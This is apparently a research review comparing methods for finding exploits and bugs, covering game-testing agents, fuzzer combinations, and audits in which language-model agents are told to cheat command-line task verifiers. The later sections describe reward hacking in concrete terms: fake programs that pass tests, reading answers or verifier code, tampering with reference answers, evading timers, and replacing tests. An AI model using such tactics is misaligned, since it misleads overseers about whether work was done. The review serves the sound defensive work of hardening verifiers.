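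Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and judged that the agent had cheated in 21.3 percent of them. The rate ranged from 17.8 percent for Soft Actor-Critic to 26.4 percent for A3C. The experts agreed well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.847).

These are rates of cheating and don't show how many exploits each algorithm found. Shihab and colleagues sort the behaviour into six broad categories, such as specification gaming and reward tampering, but two agents in the same category may have used different exploits. The results also don't show whether the algorithms found the same exploits, so a tester can't use them to judge what a second algorithm would add.

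It is also uncertain whether the algorithms caused the difference in rates. The experts found cheating in 28.7 percent of Atari episodes but 16.2 percent of episodes with simulated robots. This gap is larger than the one between A3C and Soft Actor-Critic, so a different mix of environments for each algorithm could explain the result. The mix may have differed because standard DQN and Rainbow need a fixed list of actions and can't directly control the simulated robots, while Soft Actor-Critic was designed for continuous movements like the robots'.

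Shihab and colleagues attribute Soft Actor-Critic's low rate to its conservative updates and A3C's high rate to its aggressive exploration. But Fuchs and colleagues chose Soft Actor-Critic because it explores well. If exploration drove the difference, one might expect Soft Actor-Critic to have a higher rate.

A more basic problem is that 15,247 episodes seem too few for the results reported. Fifteen environments, five algorithms and ten random seeds make 750 training runs, or about 20 episodes per run. Leaving out the pairings of DQN and Rainbow with the robots would raise this only to about 23. Yet Shihab and colleagues report that cheating emerged between episodes 200 and 800, and that the most common pattern was a gradual rise over more than 200 episodes. Perhaps they kept only a sample of episodes from longer runs, but they describe 15,247 as the number the experiments generated. Twenty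 episodes would also be far too few for these algorithms to learn most Atari games.

A program labelled the other 13,091 episodes, counting an episode as cheating if at least three of six automatic detectors flagged it. Over the full dataset, the cheating rates were 28.9 percent for A3C and 19.3 percent for Soft Actor-Critic. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that labelling episodes with the detectors' own verdicts is circular, and they treat these figures as exploratory. The similar ordering therefore only weakly supports the experts' figures.

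The January 2026 revision of the paper has a new title, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. Its abstract focuses on a method for detecting when a system exploits its evaluator, and extends the subject to language models. The rates for the five algorithms come from the 2025 version and are safest to cite only as results from that version. Even if the rates are correct, they give no reason to use five algorithms rather than one to find distinct exploits.

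### Combining evolution with reinforcement learning

A bug may appear only after a player has completed several difficult tasks. An agent that explores at random rarely gets that far, while an agent trained only to win may rush past the bug. *Wuji* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2019) combines reinforcement learning and evolution in one game tester to try to address both problems.

Wuji rewards agents for making progress in the game and for exploring it. It uses multi-objective optimization, which can pursue two goals without adding them into a single score. A common method is to keep every agent that no other agent beats on both goals. Suppose one agent wins 60 percent of its games and visits 200 different states, and a second wins 30 percent and visits 500. The search keeps both, because the first wins more and the second explores more. A third agent that wins 25 percent and visits 400 states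 is worse than the second on both goals, so the search drops it.

The researchers first analysed 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games and derived four *oracles*, automatic checks that detect when something has gone wrong. They then tested Wuji on one simple game and two popular commercial games. They report that it explored the games and detected bugs effectively, and that it found three previously unknown bugs in the commercial games, which the developers confirmed.

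The three confirmed bugs are stronger evidence than a count of visited states, since somebody had to recognize each one as a real fault. But the bugs alone can't show what the combination added. Wuji differs from an ordinary reinforcement learner because it uses evolution and also rewards exploration, so a reinforcement learner with the same exploration reward and playing time might have found all three.

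Wuji's oracles are also better suited to detecting bugs than exploits. A program can detect a crash without any information about the designer's intent, but an agent that exploits a flawed scoring rule may appear to be playing a normal and very successful game. This is why the NHL researchers still needed people to review their results.

Language-model agents are a different kind of searcher. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) describes a tester called TITAN that completed 95 percent of its tasks, significantly more than existing automated approaches. TITAN also found four previously unknown bugs that those approaches missed. Eight real game-testing operations use it.

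The four bugs suggest that a new kind of searcher can find faults that older ones miss. They don't show whether the older methods find any bugs that TITAN misses, which a tester would need to know before deciding whether to replace those methods with TITAN or use both.

### Rewarding agents for reaching new places

A tester can also change what the agent looks for. In their earlier work at Electronic Arts, Bergdahl and colleagues let the tester define the reward, so the same framework could train an agent to explore a game or to exploit its mechanics. Several later projects focused on exploration.

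Fuchs and colleagues describe two methods that reward agents for exploring a game. Gordillo and colleagues published one in 2021 that counts how often the agent has visited each part of the game map and gives a bonus for visiting less familiar parts. In a common version of this idea, the bonus for the nth visit to a place is 1/√n. It falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth, so the agent has less and less incentive to return. In 2022, Sestini and colleagues introduced agents that play somewhat like humans but also get a bonus for reaching new states, which could help testers look for problems near the routes that real players take.

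According to Fuchs and colleagues, these methods cover games well, but the pressure to explore makes the agents worse at the original goal. This matters because an exploit needs a high score as well as unusual behaviour. An agent rewarded mainly for visiting new places would probably find the lagoon in CoastRunners, then leave before learning to time its circles. Its position log would show excellent coverage but might contain no sign of an unusual score.

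*Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing* (2022) also compared Go-Explore mainly with the exploration bonus. Reachability testing checks whether players can get to the places the designer intended and whether they can get anywhere that should be out of bounds. Simple rules based on the game's *navigation mesh*, a map of the surfaces computer-controlled characters can walk on, helped the algorithm choose promising places to continue exploring from.

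Go-Explore covered much more of the navigation mesh and reached many more distinct positions than the other methods, including reinforcement learning with a curiosity bonus. It needed no human demonstrations or knowledge of the game's physics. With several agents running in parallel on a single machine, it fully covered a 1.5 km by 1.5 km world within ten hours.

This is direct evidence that the search method affects where an agent gets to in a game. As with TITAN, however, the totals don't show whether the weaker method reached any places the stronger one missed.

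Go-Explore also used the navigation mesh for guidance. Giving the curiosity-driven learner a reward based on the same mesh would help show how much of the difference came from Go-Explore's returns to earlier places and how much came from the extra information.

### Novelty as a tiebreaker

The budgets are easier to compare in a study of two small games written in Scratch, a programming language for children. *Combining Neuroevolution with the Search for Novelty* (Feldmeier and Fraser, 2024) extends Neatest, a tool that evolves neural networks to play a game. Each Neatest search targets one statement in the game's code that no test has yet run. A network scores better the closer it comes to making the program run that statement.

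One of the games is a maze where the player must touch an orange portal to reach the next level. A wall stands between the player and the portal, and the route around it first leads away from the portal. Neatest measures the distance to the portal, so it penalizes networks that start along the correct route.

In the other game, the player clicks on a ball to earn points and spends them in a series of menus. Many of the rules depend on the name of the current menu. The program can check whether the name is right, but when it is wrong, the search gets no useful measure of how close it was. Most networks therefore receive the same score however they behave.

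Feldmeier and Fraser modified the search to break ties by novelty. When two networks had equal scores, it preferred the one whose behaviour was farther from that of its 15 nearest neighbours in the archive. They ran the original and modified versions ten times on each game, giving every run ten hours on the same type of processor and a population of 150 networks. The modified version's ten hours included the time it spent calculating novelty.

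| Game | Average code coverage, original | Average code coverage, with novelty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maze | 79.52% | 82.73% |
| Clicking game | 45.79% | 47.99% |

The gain in the maze was statistically significant, and a randomly chosen run with novelty had about an 85 percent chance of doing better than a randomly chosen run without it. All ten runs with novelty reached the next level, compared with seven of ten for the original. That difference could be luck, because a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five if both versions were equally likely to reach the next level.

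In the clicking game, the original version stopped making much progress after about an hour, while the version with novelty improved sharply after five or six hours. Feldmeier and Fraser think this is because the archive had by then filled with common behaviours, so unusual ones stood out more easily. A two-hour comparison would have missed most of this benefit.

They chose both games because they expected novelty to help, so the average gain on ordinary games may be smaller. Their measure of difference could also hide some behaviours. They described each final state by a list of numbers, including the positions, sizes and directions of the figures on the screen, and compared the lists by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them but not on their magnitudes. The two-number lists (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8) would therefore count as identical, although they could describe quite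 different positions. Longer lists make such coincidences less likely, but a distance that also accounts for magnitude would avoid the problem.

### Coverage and bugs are different measures

Feldmeier and Fraser measured the share of the program's blocks that the tests ran, not the number of bugs they found, and they warn that just starting a Scratch game can run many of its blocks. A fault may also depend on the conditions under which a block runs. Suppose a game awards a bonus for finishing a level and mistakenly awards it again if the player steps backwards through the exit. A test that finishes the level normally runs the bonus code, so a coverage tool marks that code as tested, even though the exploit remains undiscovered until an agent steps backwards through the exit.

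They suggest evolving several tests for the same part of the code, each reaching it in a different state. This could help novelty search find faults, though it might barely change coverage.

The positions an agent reaches are more informative for some simulator bugs. If an agent stands inside a solid wall, its position alone is good evidence of a fault. Finding more out-of-bounds positions therefore provides more evidence of bugs, although a thousand of them may all come from one hole in a fence. Reaching more of the places where players are supposed to go doesn't provide the same evidence.

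Coverage is least informative about reward bugs that come from combining ordinary actions in unexpected ways. The NHL agents all skated on the same rink and scored against the same goalie, so a map of visited positions or a list of executed code might look nearly the same after ten strategies as after two, even though the ten gave testers far more to inspect.

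## Controlled comparisons in software fuzzing and simulation-based testing

Fuzzing looks for crashes by feeding a program generated inputs. Researchers can test the value of diversity more directly in fuzzing than in the game studies, because they can count distinct bugs, give every fuzzer the same processor time, and run several fuzzers together.

### Combining four fuzzers

*EnFuzz* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) tested six fuzzers on 24 real programs from a Google test suite. Fuzzers like these usually keep a pool of *seeds* (inputs that reached new code or caused a crash) and slightly alter them to produce new inputs. AFL looks for new jumps between blocks of code, whereas libFuzzer looks for new blocks. AFLFast and FairFuzz are versions of AFL that concentrate on rarely used parts of the program. Radamsa varies valid sample files, and QSYM analyses the program's conditions to work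 out which inputs would satisfy them.

The combination ran AFL, AFLFast, libFuzzer and Radamsa together on four processor cores for 24 hours. Every two minutes, it passed each fuzzer the useful seeds the others had found. Each of the six fuzzers also ran by itself on four cores for 24 hours, so the total processor time was equal. Chen and colleagues repeated everything ten times.

| Searcher | Average number of distinct bugs |
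|---|---:|
| Combination of four | 60 |
| libFuzzer | 37 |
| AFL | 34 |
| QSYM | 33 |
| Radamsa | 31 |
| FairFuzz | 30 |
| AFLFast | 25 |

The combination found over 60 percent more bugs than libFuzzer, the best single fuzzer. The exact figure is uncertain because libFuzzer's results for the 24 programs add up to 36, not the printed total of 37.

Much of this advantage comes from not having to know which fuzzer suits which program. In one program, libFuzzer found four bugs and the other single fuzzers found none. In a version of the encryption library OpenSSL, AFL found five and libFuzzer found one. Across all the programs, the combination found 60 bugs and libFuzzer found 36. Choosing the best single fuzzer for each program would have found 53, which accounts for 17 of the 24 extra bugs, while the other seven required combining fuzzers.

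Combining fuzzers helped more when Chen and colleagues looked for unknown bugs in 15 other programs. The combination again found 60 bugs, while AFL, the best single fuzzer, found 35. Even picking the best single fuzzer for each program would have found only 44. But Chen and colleagues don't report repeating this test, so luck could have played a larger part.

### What sharing contributes

Fuzzers that share seeds can find bugs that none of them could find alone. Chen and colleagues give the example of a program that crashes only when one input string is "Magic Str" and the other is "Magic Num". Suppose one fuzzer is good at guessing the first string and another is good at guessing the second. Neither reaches the crash if they run separately. But if the first fuzzer shares an input containing "Magic Str", the second can keep that string and work out the other. The formulas for expected coverage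 don't account for the effect of sharing seeds because they assume that runs are independent.

To measure the effect of sharing seeds, Chen and colleagues ran four fuzzers on four cores: two copies of AFL, one of AFLFast and one of FairFuzz. This set found 12 bugs without sharing and 37 with it. Four copies of AFL, also sharing seeds, found 34. Sharing therefore added 25 bugs, while replacing two of the four AFL copies with closely related fuzzers added only three.

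A less closely related fuzzer helped more. Replacing the second copy of AFL with libFuzzer raised the total number of bugs found from 37 to 53, while replacing it with QSYM raised the total only to 41. LibFuzzer's quality probably explains only part of its gain, since alone it found only two or three more bugs than AFL.

The experiment didn't include a group of AFL copies that don't share seeds, so it can't show whether variety helps searchers that work separately, as reinforcement learning agents usually do. It shows only that four slightly different fuzzers working separately found far fewer bugs than four copies of one fuzzer that shared seeds.

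It is also hard to explain why AFL found seven bugs in 24 hours on one core but 34 on four, nearly five times the bugs for four times the processor time. Böhme and Falk found the opposite pattern, with each additional bug requiring more computation than the last. Sharing seeds can't easily explain the disproportionate gain, because a single copy of AFL already has access to all its own seeds.

### A second test with eleven fuzzers

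*autofz* (Fu, Lee and Kim, 2023) combines fuzzers and changes how it divides processor time among them as it runs. At the start of each round, it tries every fuzzer in turns of 30 seconds, for up to five minutes each, and records which paths through the program each one covers. If the best fuzzer is far enough ahead of the worst, it gets all the remaining time in the round. Otherwise, the fuzzers share the time in proportion to the paths each one covered, not counting paths that all of them covered. The fuzzers also share seeds. This way of dividing time loosely resembles the rule that Bubeck and colleagues devised for dividing requests among searchers.

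The autofz paper compares autofz with the 11 fuzzers it combines on 12 programs, running each fuzzer on one core for 24 hours and repeating the runs ten times. Autofz found 35.7 bugs on average, 36 percent more than the 26.3 found by Redqueen, the best single fuzzer. The paper's summary reports a 152 percent advantage, apparently over the average single fuzzer.

The bugs found by the best single fuzzer on each program add up to 34.7, almost the same as autofz found. Autofz beat every single fuzzer on four programs, lost to at least one on seven, and tied on one where no fuzzer found a bug. Its largest loss was on a program that extracts text from PDF files, where it found 3.7 bugs and Redqueen found 9.1. So autofz did about as well overall as choosing the best fuzzer for each program in advance. That is useful, but it is weaker evidence than *EnFuzz* gives that a combination can find bugs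 that none of its members can find alone.

The code coverage results were more favourable to autofz. According to Fu and colleagues, it covered more code than the best single fuzzer on 11 of the 12 programs. As in the game studies, reaching more of a program did not reliably mean finding more faults.

Across all ten repetitions, the searchers together found 146 distinct bugs, of which autofz found 78, LAF-Intel 65 and Redqueen 63. Redqueen found 15 bugs that no other searcher found, LearnAFL found 13 and Angora found 12. Even Radamsa, which averaged only 8.3 bugs per repetition, found four bugs that every other searcher missed, all in a JavaScript interpreter. A tester who kept only the best fuzzer would have missed many bugs, but autofz also missed 68 that its member fuzzers had found when they ran alone.

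### When the best member beats the mix

Fu and colleagues also compared combinations of fuzzers on eight of the programs, giving each combination a total of 24 hours of processor time. Each single fuzzer had already had 24 hours on the same programs, so each combination can be compared with its best member.

| Combination | Bugs found by the combination | Best member alone | Bugs found by that member |
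|---|---:|---|---:|
| AFL, AFLFast, FairFuzz and QSYM, with equal time | 6.4 | FairFuzz | 8.6 |
| Those four plus LAF-Intel and Radamsa, managed by autofz | 18.5 | LAF-Intel | 20.1 |
| Ten fuzzers, managed by autofz | 33.0 | Redqueen | 22.1 |

This comparison is rough because the results come from separate runs, and the combinations used several cores for fewer hours. The first two differences may also be due to chance. Still, neither smaller combination showed an advantage over running its best member alone.

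Chen and colleagues had also tested the four-fuzzer combination, and it found 41 bugs while AFL alone found 34. In the later experiment, the combination did slightly worse than AFL, which found 6.5. One reason may be that QSYM received a quarter of the combination's time, though it found no bugs in any of the 12 programs when it ran alone. Fu and colleagues say QSYM takes a long time to start up, and the combination had only six hours on four cores.

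This doesn't directly test the 60-bug result, because libFuzzer, an important part of that combination, didn't work with these eight programs. On 12 programs from Google's suite, Fu and colleagues tested a combination of four fuzzers that included libFuzzer. It and autofz with all 11 fuzzers each found 3.3 bugs on average, too few to tell whether one was better.

Adding a fuzzer can also reduce coverage, as happened in tests on one program when the researchers added AFL, which ranked ninth of 11 there, to a set of five. The manager gave AFL only 2 percent of the time it could allocate freely, but the trial periods brought AFL's share of the total to 8 percent. A tester who added a weak optimizer to an exploit search would likewise use up runs finding out that it is weak.

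### How planted bugs can pick the wrong winner

Comparisons on planted bugs depend heavily on which bugs the experimenters plant. Chen and colleagues also tested four small Linux utilities containing hard-to-reach artificial bugs. With four cores each, AFL found 14 of the bugs and QSYM found 1,170. A combination of AFL, AFLFast, FairFuzz and QSYM found 1,178.

The combination found 84 times as many bugs as AFL but less than 1 percent more than QSYM. Nearly all the benefit came from including QSYM, the one fuzzer that could compute inputs that satisfy complicated conditions in the code.

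A tester choosing a single fuzzer from these results would have picked QSYM, which did slightly worse than AFL on the 24 real programs. Chen and colleagues think QSYM's method works well on small programs but struggles with large ones. Comparing optimizers on planted exploits could be misleading in the same way. If every planted exploit requires an agent to read the verifier's code, for instance, a language model will probably look far better than reinforcement learning, even if many of the environment's real exploits depend on precise movement.

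### Quality-diversity search for boundaries

Software often fails at the boundary between two kinds of input. A date function should accept 28 February 2021 and reject 29 February 2021, for example, and a programmer can easily get that rule wrong. To find boundaries automatically, a search can look for pairs of inputs with a high *program derivative*:

program derivative = distance between outputs / distance between inputs.

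A pair of inputs has a high program derivative when a small difference between the inputs makes a large difference to the output. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) introduced AutoBVA, a tool that searches for such pairs. *SETBVE* (2026) describes a tool that also looks for variety by keeping an archive like the one in MAP-Elites. The archive sorts pairs into cells by the number of inputs in the pair that cause an error, the total length of the inputs, how much their lengths vary, and a measure of how the two outputs differ. Each cell keeps the pair with the highest program derivative.

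The researchers compared SETBVE and AutoBVA on ten small programs, repeating each experiment 20 times. On the date function, different versions of SETBVE filled 52 to 80 percent of the cells that any run filled, while AutoBVA filled about 5 percent. The pairs in SETBVE's archive tended to have somewhat lower program derivatives than AutoBVA's.

This is a large difference, but SETBVE is designed to fill cells and AutoBVA is not. The result also gives little support to quality-diversity search in particular. One version of SETBVE only generated random pairs and sorted them into the archive, without using the archive to guide the search, and it did about as well as the versions that mutated stored pairs. For these programs, most of the benefit seems to have come from sampling widely and keeping a varied record.

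Cells also don't correspond well to distinct faults. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* notes that the last valid days of February 2021 and February 2022 reveal the same boundary, so finding both adds little. SETBVE's grid would put the input pairs for both dates in the same cell, as a tester would want. But it would also put the end of April in that cell, because the inputs have the same lengths and cause the same kind of error. If the function handled February correctly and April wrongly, the archive might keep only the February pair. Conversely, the end of February in the year 999 would get its own cell because the year has fewer digits.

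The comparison didn't count bugs. AutoBVA, which filled far fewer cells, had previously revealed unexpected behaviour in a standard function of the Julia programming language and led to a correction in its documentation.

*Searching for test data with feature diversity* (2017) reports that Marculescu and colleagues used novelty search and MAP-Elites to generate test inputs for a clustering algorithm. Both methods produced more diverse test cases than an objective-based evolutionary algorithm, which missed over 80 percent of the outputs that the other two produced. Many of those outputs may have been correct, so the comparison doesn't show whether novelty search and MAP-Elites found more bugs.

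### How far the comparison with exploits holds

A fuzzer varies the inputs to a fixed program, much as exploit search varies the sequence of actions in a fixed environment. Fuzzing is therefore closer to exploit search than many other kinds of automated testing are.

*DeepHyperion* (2021) uses MAP-Elites to test neural networks. For an image classifier, the grid can sort images by features such as boldness, and each cell keeps the image that the network comes closest to misclassifying, or misclassifies most badly. This search varies the inputs to find faults in the network, whereas a search for exploits varies the agent's behaviour to find faults in the environment. If an environment generates many levels, an exploit may exist in only a few of them, so the two approaches could be combined, with one search varying the level and another looking for exploits within it.

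A more serious difference, as with Wuji's automatic checks, is that exploits are harder to recognize than crashes. Chen and colleagues used AddressSanitizer, which stops a program when it misuses memory, and then grouped the crashes automatically by where they occurred. Exploit search usually needs a person for this step. Suppose a varied set of optimizers produces 60 suspicious strategies containing six exploits, while a single learner produces 20 containing five. If each strategy takes ten minutes to review, the sixth exploit takes more than six extra hours to find, and a comparison that matches only processor time would not count those hours.

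Fuzzers can also share their discoveries more easily than optimizers can, because a seed is a file that any fuzzer can use, whereas an agent usually can't use the parameters of a different neural network. Optimizers can still share action sequences or saved simulator states. For example, an evolutionary search might find a way through a wall, and a reinforcement learning agent could then start on the other side and learn what can be gained there. If a tester runs the optimizers separately, results from fuzzers that shared seeds probably overstate how much combining optimizers will help.

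The single searchers also differ, which could make diversity more valuable in exploit search than in fuzzing. Fuzzers such as AFL already resemble a search with an archive, because they save inputs that reach new code and keep searching after they find a crash. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent tends to settle on one high-scoring strategy, as the ice hockey agents did, so a varied set of optimizers might beat reruns of such an agent by more than the 36 or 60 percent seen in fuzzing. The advantage would probably be smaller against a learner that masks the exploits it has already found, since such a learner is more like a single fuzzer.

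## Audits of environments built for language-model agents

A fuzzer or a reinforcement learner has to find a flaw by chance before it can exploit it. A language-model agent has probably read a great deal of test code, and when a tester tells it to cheat, it can inspect the task and guess at a weakness on its first attempt.

### How a hacker agent searches

Zhong and colleagues turn an ordinary agent into a hacker agent by adding a few sentences to the task description that tell it to pass the verifier without doing the task. The agent works at a command line inside a container, a sealed-off copy of the computer system the task needs. It reads files, runs commands and leaves its work in the container. The verifier then runs and returns a reward.

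The model's parameters stay the same throughout, but its plans can vary from one attempt at a task to the next because language models generate text partly at random. The tester can also show the agent summaries of its failed attempts to steer it away from repeating them.

This kind of search should make some exploits much easier to reach. Random exploration is very unlikely to find an exploit that needs 20 exact actions, but an agent that understands the code may work out all 20 in advance. A hacker agent is probably worse at finding exploits that depend on precise timing in a physics simulation, or that are unlike anything it has read about.

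Sometimes a hacker agent ignores the instruction to cheat and does the task properly. The verifier gives the same reward either way, so these studies rely mostly on another language model to separate the cheats from the honest solutions.

### How many tasks agents can cheat on

Zhong and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on five collections of command-line tasks. The agents could not see the verifier's source code. *Terminal Wrench* describes the dataset that resulted from this two-stage audit. The first stage covered every task and identified 395 on which an agent seemed to have cheated. In the second, agents made 6,289 further attempts on those tasks.

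The verifiers rewarded 4,848 of these attempts. The judging model classed 3,632 of them (75 percent) as cheats and the rest as honest solutions. The researchers manually checked the first 49 environments with a confirmed cheat and found no false alarms, but this check doesn't measure how many cheats the judge missed. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) notes that the dataset labels some of the recorded cheats "non-serious".

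Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents could cheat on 323 of 1,968 tasks, or 16 percent. That total counts 108 tasks twice because they appear in two of the collections. Among the 1,860 distinct tasks, the share is 17 percent.

In October 2026, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues published a follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. It reports 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860, or 22 percent, for the same three models and the same 3,632 cheats. Both papers count 238 hackable tasks in SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks. The follow-up raises the count for the other four collections, all in the Terminal-Bench family, from 85 to 171, and the count for Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone from 13 of 89 tasks to 47.

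The follow-up's appendix doesn't explain the increase. A different way of merging duplicates can't account for all of it, because *Terminal Wrench* lists only 107 hackable tasks in the Terminal-Bench family even when it counts shared tasks twice. *Terminal Wrench* also places all 3,632 cheats in 331 tasks, so the same cheats can't show that 409 tasks are hackable. The extra tasks may come from trials outside the published dataset, or one of the papers may contain a mistake. Until someone explains the difference, the public data support the figure of about 17 percent.

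The papers give less detail on the number of distinct exploits. Zhong and colleagues describe three tricks for the virtual display task. They also say that many hackable tasks allow several independent exploits, but not how many tasks or how many exploits each allows. *Terminal Wrench* sorts the cheats into 11 broad, overlapping classes. The largest, with 2,243 cheats, contains programs that pass the tests but do no real work, such as a disk-health monitor that assessed disks by the names of their data files. Other classes include made-up output (1,071), reading the answers or the verifier's code (529) and replacing system tools (428).

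### What each model contributed

The dataset also breaks down the second-stage attempts by model.

| Model | Attempts | Cheats | Honest solutions | No reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,462 | 1,119 (45%) | 1,027 (42%) | 316 (13%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,163 | 1,495 (69%) | 38 (2%) | 630 (29%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,664 | 1,018 (61%) | 151 (9%) | 495 (30%) |

Opus earned the reward most often, but in 42 percent of its attempts it did so by solving the task instead of exploiting the environment. The follow-up uses a prompt that tells the agent to stop and report failure if it finds no way to cheat, which might reduce the number of attempts wasted this way.

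*Terminal Wrench* and the two later papers do not report which tasks and exploits the models had in common, so readers cannot measure what a second model adds.

*Terminal Wrench* offers one indirect sign that the models cheat differently. A monitoring model rated how suspicious each attempt looked from the agent's actions alone, without its commentary. It rated a GPT-5.4 cheat as more suspicious than an honest solution about 95 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for a Gemini cheat. The paper suggests that the models have different styles of exploit, but GPT-5.4 could also be carrying out the same exploits more conspicuously.

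Anyone could calculate the overlap from the public dataset, which sorts attempts by task and model and has roughly five to eight per model on each task. One could group the cheats by the repair they need, then compare six attempts by Gemini with two by each of the three models. The result would apply only to tasks on which some model had already cheated.

### Attack, repair and attack again

Zhong and colleagues also built a system that repairs verifiers automatically. It gives three language-model agents different jobs and repeats these steps.

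1. The hacker makes up to three attempts to cheat. After a failure, it sees a summary of what went wrong.
2. The fixer studies the successful cheat and changes the verifier or the environment to block it.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the repair stays. Otherwise the system discards the repair and tells the fixer why the solver failed.

The loop ends when all three attacks in a round fail, or after ten rounds.

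Like the masked search on ice hockey, this loop stops the searcher from earning the same reward twice. The tester ends up with both a list of exploits and a repaired verifier, though earlier repairs may have introduced some of the later exploits.

The breadth of each repair also affects what the loop finds next. A narrow repair lets the hacker reuse the same exploit with a small change, and Zhong and colleagues tell it in the prompt that such a change is sometimes enough. A broad repair pushes it towards a different kind of exploit. The number of rounds is therefore a poor measure of how many distinct exploits the loop has found.

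The stopping rule is also weak, because the loop labels the verifier robust after the hacker fails three times in a row. If the hacker has a 20 percent chance of finding a remaining exploit on each attempt, it will fail all three about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

Two additions broaden the search without changing the hacker's model. The hacker gets read-only access to the verifier's source code, and fixers working on different tasks can share general repairs, such as a safer way of measuring time, so that fixing a weakness on one task also fixes it on the others.

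### A second model or the verifier's source

Zhong and colleagues tested these additions separately on KernelBench. The experiment comes close to showing whether one model's attacks cover another's. The hacker and fixer were both Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The basic KernelBench tasks share a verifier, so the researchers evaluated the repairs on only one, matrix multiplication.

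Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each made 49 attempts to cheat on this task. They saw neither the verifier's source nor any hints about known exploits. The researchers then scored the same 98 programs against every version of the verifier. An attempt counted as successful if the verifier reported that the program ran at least 12 times as fast as the reference.

| How Gemini 3 Flash searched for exploits to repair | Success of Gemini 3.1 Pro | Success of Claude Opus 4.7 |
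|---|---:|---:|
| No search or repair | 76% | 61% |
| Without the source or sharing between tasks | 20% | 61% |
| Without the source, with sharing | 0% | 6% |
| With the source, without sharing | 0% | 0% |
| With the source and sharing | 0% | 0% |

Repairs based on Flash's blind attacks stopped most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's cheats but had no effect on Opus's success rate. A natural explanation is that the two Google models cheat in similar ways, while Opus used something Flash had not tried. If so, adding Opus or another unrelated model as a second hacker would have helped.

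But giving Flash the source code brought both success rates to zero without a second model, so in this experiment extra information had the effect one might have expected from adding a different model.

The row for sharing without the source further weakens the case for a second model. Those repairs came from Flash's blind attacks on many tasks with the same verifier, and they cut Opus's success rate to 6 percent. Evidently Flash could find most of the weaknesses Opus used, or similar ones, given enough opportunities. The first blind search may have failed because it was short, not because Flash was the wrong model.

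The blind loop without sharing stopped in its second round, whereas the loop with source access continued until its eighth. Source access probably helped the hacker keep finding exploits, but it also led to more attacks and more repairs. The comparison didn't match the loops' budgets, and it didn't include a loop that used both Flash and Opus as hackers.

These figures also come from one task with 49 attempts per model. The 61 percent for Opus represents 30 programs, which might all rely on the same weakness. If so, a single repair could account for the whole difference between 61 percent and zero. Zero successes in 49 independent attempts would also be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 percent.

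### What happened on more varied tasks

Access to the verifier's source mattered less on Terminal-Bench, where tasks have less in common. Zhong and colleagues tested 77 of its tasks, again with Flash in the loop and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the outside attacker. Without repairs, about 42 percent of the attacks succeeded. Source access alone cut this to 24 percent, sharing alone to 22 percent, and the two together to 17 percent. The experiment didn't include a loop without either addition or a second outside attacker, so it can't repeat the comparison between Gemini and Opus.

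The follow-up gives better evidence about source access because it covers 102 Terminal-Bench tasks and uses models from different companies. Its hacker is GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker OpenAI model, and one of its outside attackers is Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

The researchers first moved each verifier into a fresh container and gave it only selected files from the agent's container. This change alone, made without a hacker agent, reduced Opus 5's success rate from 70 to 30 percent. Better separation between the agent and the verifier can therefore remove some of the most common exploits in bulk, without a search.

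Fifteen rounds of the loop with source access reduced Opus 5's success rate from 30 percent to 12 percent. Without source access, the loop reduced it only to 26 percent, and most of that drop came in the first two rounds. This fits the KernelBench result, in which blind attacks by one company's model gave little protection against another company's model.

The budgets again differed. The researchers estimate that model fees were about $153 for the loop with the source and $56 for the blind loop. They tested the blind loop's repairs only against Opus 5. Testing them against GPT-5.6-Sol, a stronger relative of Luna, would have shown whether blind attacks protect better against a related model.

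Source access doesn't guarantee that the hacker will find every exploit. When Opus 5 could read the repaired verifiers, it still cheated successfully in 63 percent of attempts, and at least once on about 72 percent of the tasks, with three attempts at each. Opus 5, the stronger model, therefore found many exploits that Luna had missed with the same information.

On one KernelBench task in the follow-up, attacks by GPT-5.6-Terra, another of the weaker models, led to five successive repairs of the verifier. The attacks first tampered with the reference answers, then did less work while being timed, and finally reused stored results. After the fifth repair, three attacks failed and the loop classified the verifier as robust. Opus 5 then found a way to do the computation where the timer didn't measure it. A second searcher can therefore find exploits that the first missed, though Opus 5 may have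 succeeded because it is stronger and not because it searches differently.

### Repeated search or one large repair

A tester might also collect many attacks before repairing anything. The follow-up tested this on the same 102 tasks. The one-off version allowed Luna up to 45 attacks on the unrepaired verifier, stopped after 15 successes, and asked the fixer for a single repair to address the successful attacks. The repeated version allowed up to 15 rounds of three attacks, so both had the same limit of 45.

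| Method | Opus 5 cheats, without the source | Opus 5 cheats, with the source | Opus 5 solves honestly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate container only | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| One repair, with checks for honest solutions | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| One repair, without those checks | 18.6% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Repeated attacks and repairs | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Repeated search did best against both kinds of attack while accepting nearly as many honest solutions as before, probably for the same reason that masking helped in ice hockey. Each repair forces the next attack to use a different exploit, whereas 15 successful attacks on the same verifier may all use the easiest one. The paper doesn't report how many distinct exploits the 15 attacks contained, so this explanation is an inference.

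In one software task, Luna first replaced the original tests with its own. As the fixer blocked each exploit, Luna moved on to disabling the function that compared answers, fabricating the expected answers, skipping tests and exiting early. The version repaired only once also protected the original tests, but it still relied on a comparison function that the agent could alter. Opus 5, reading the source, cheated in all three attempts against that version and in none of three against the version repaired repeatedly.

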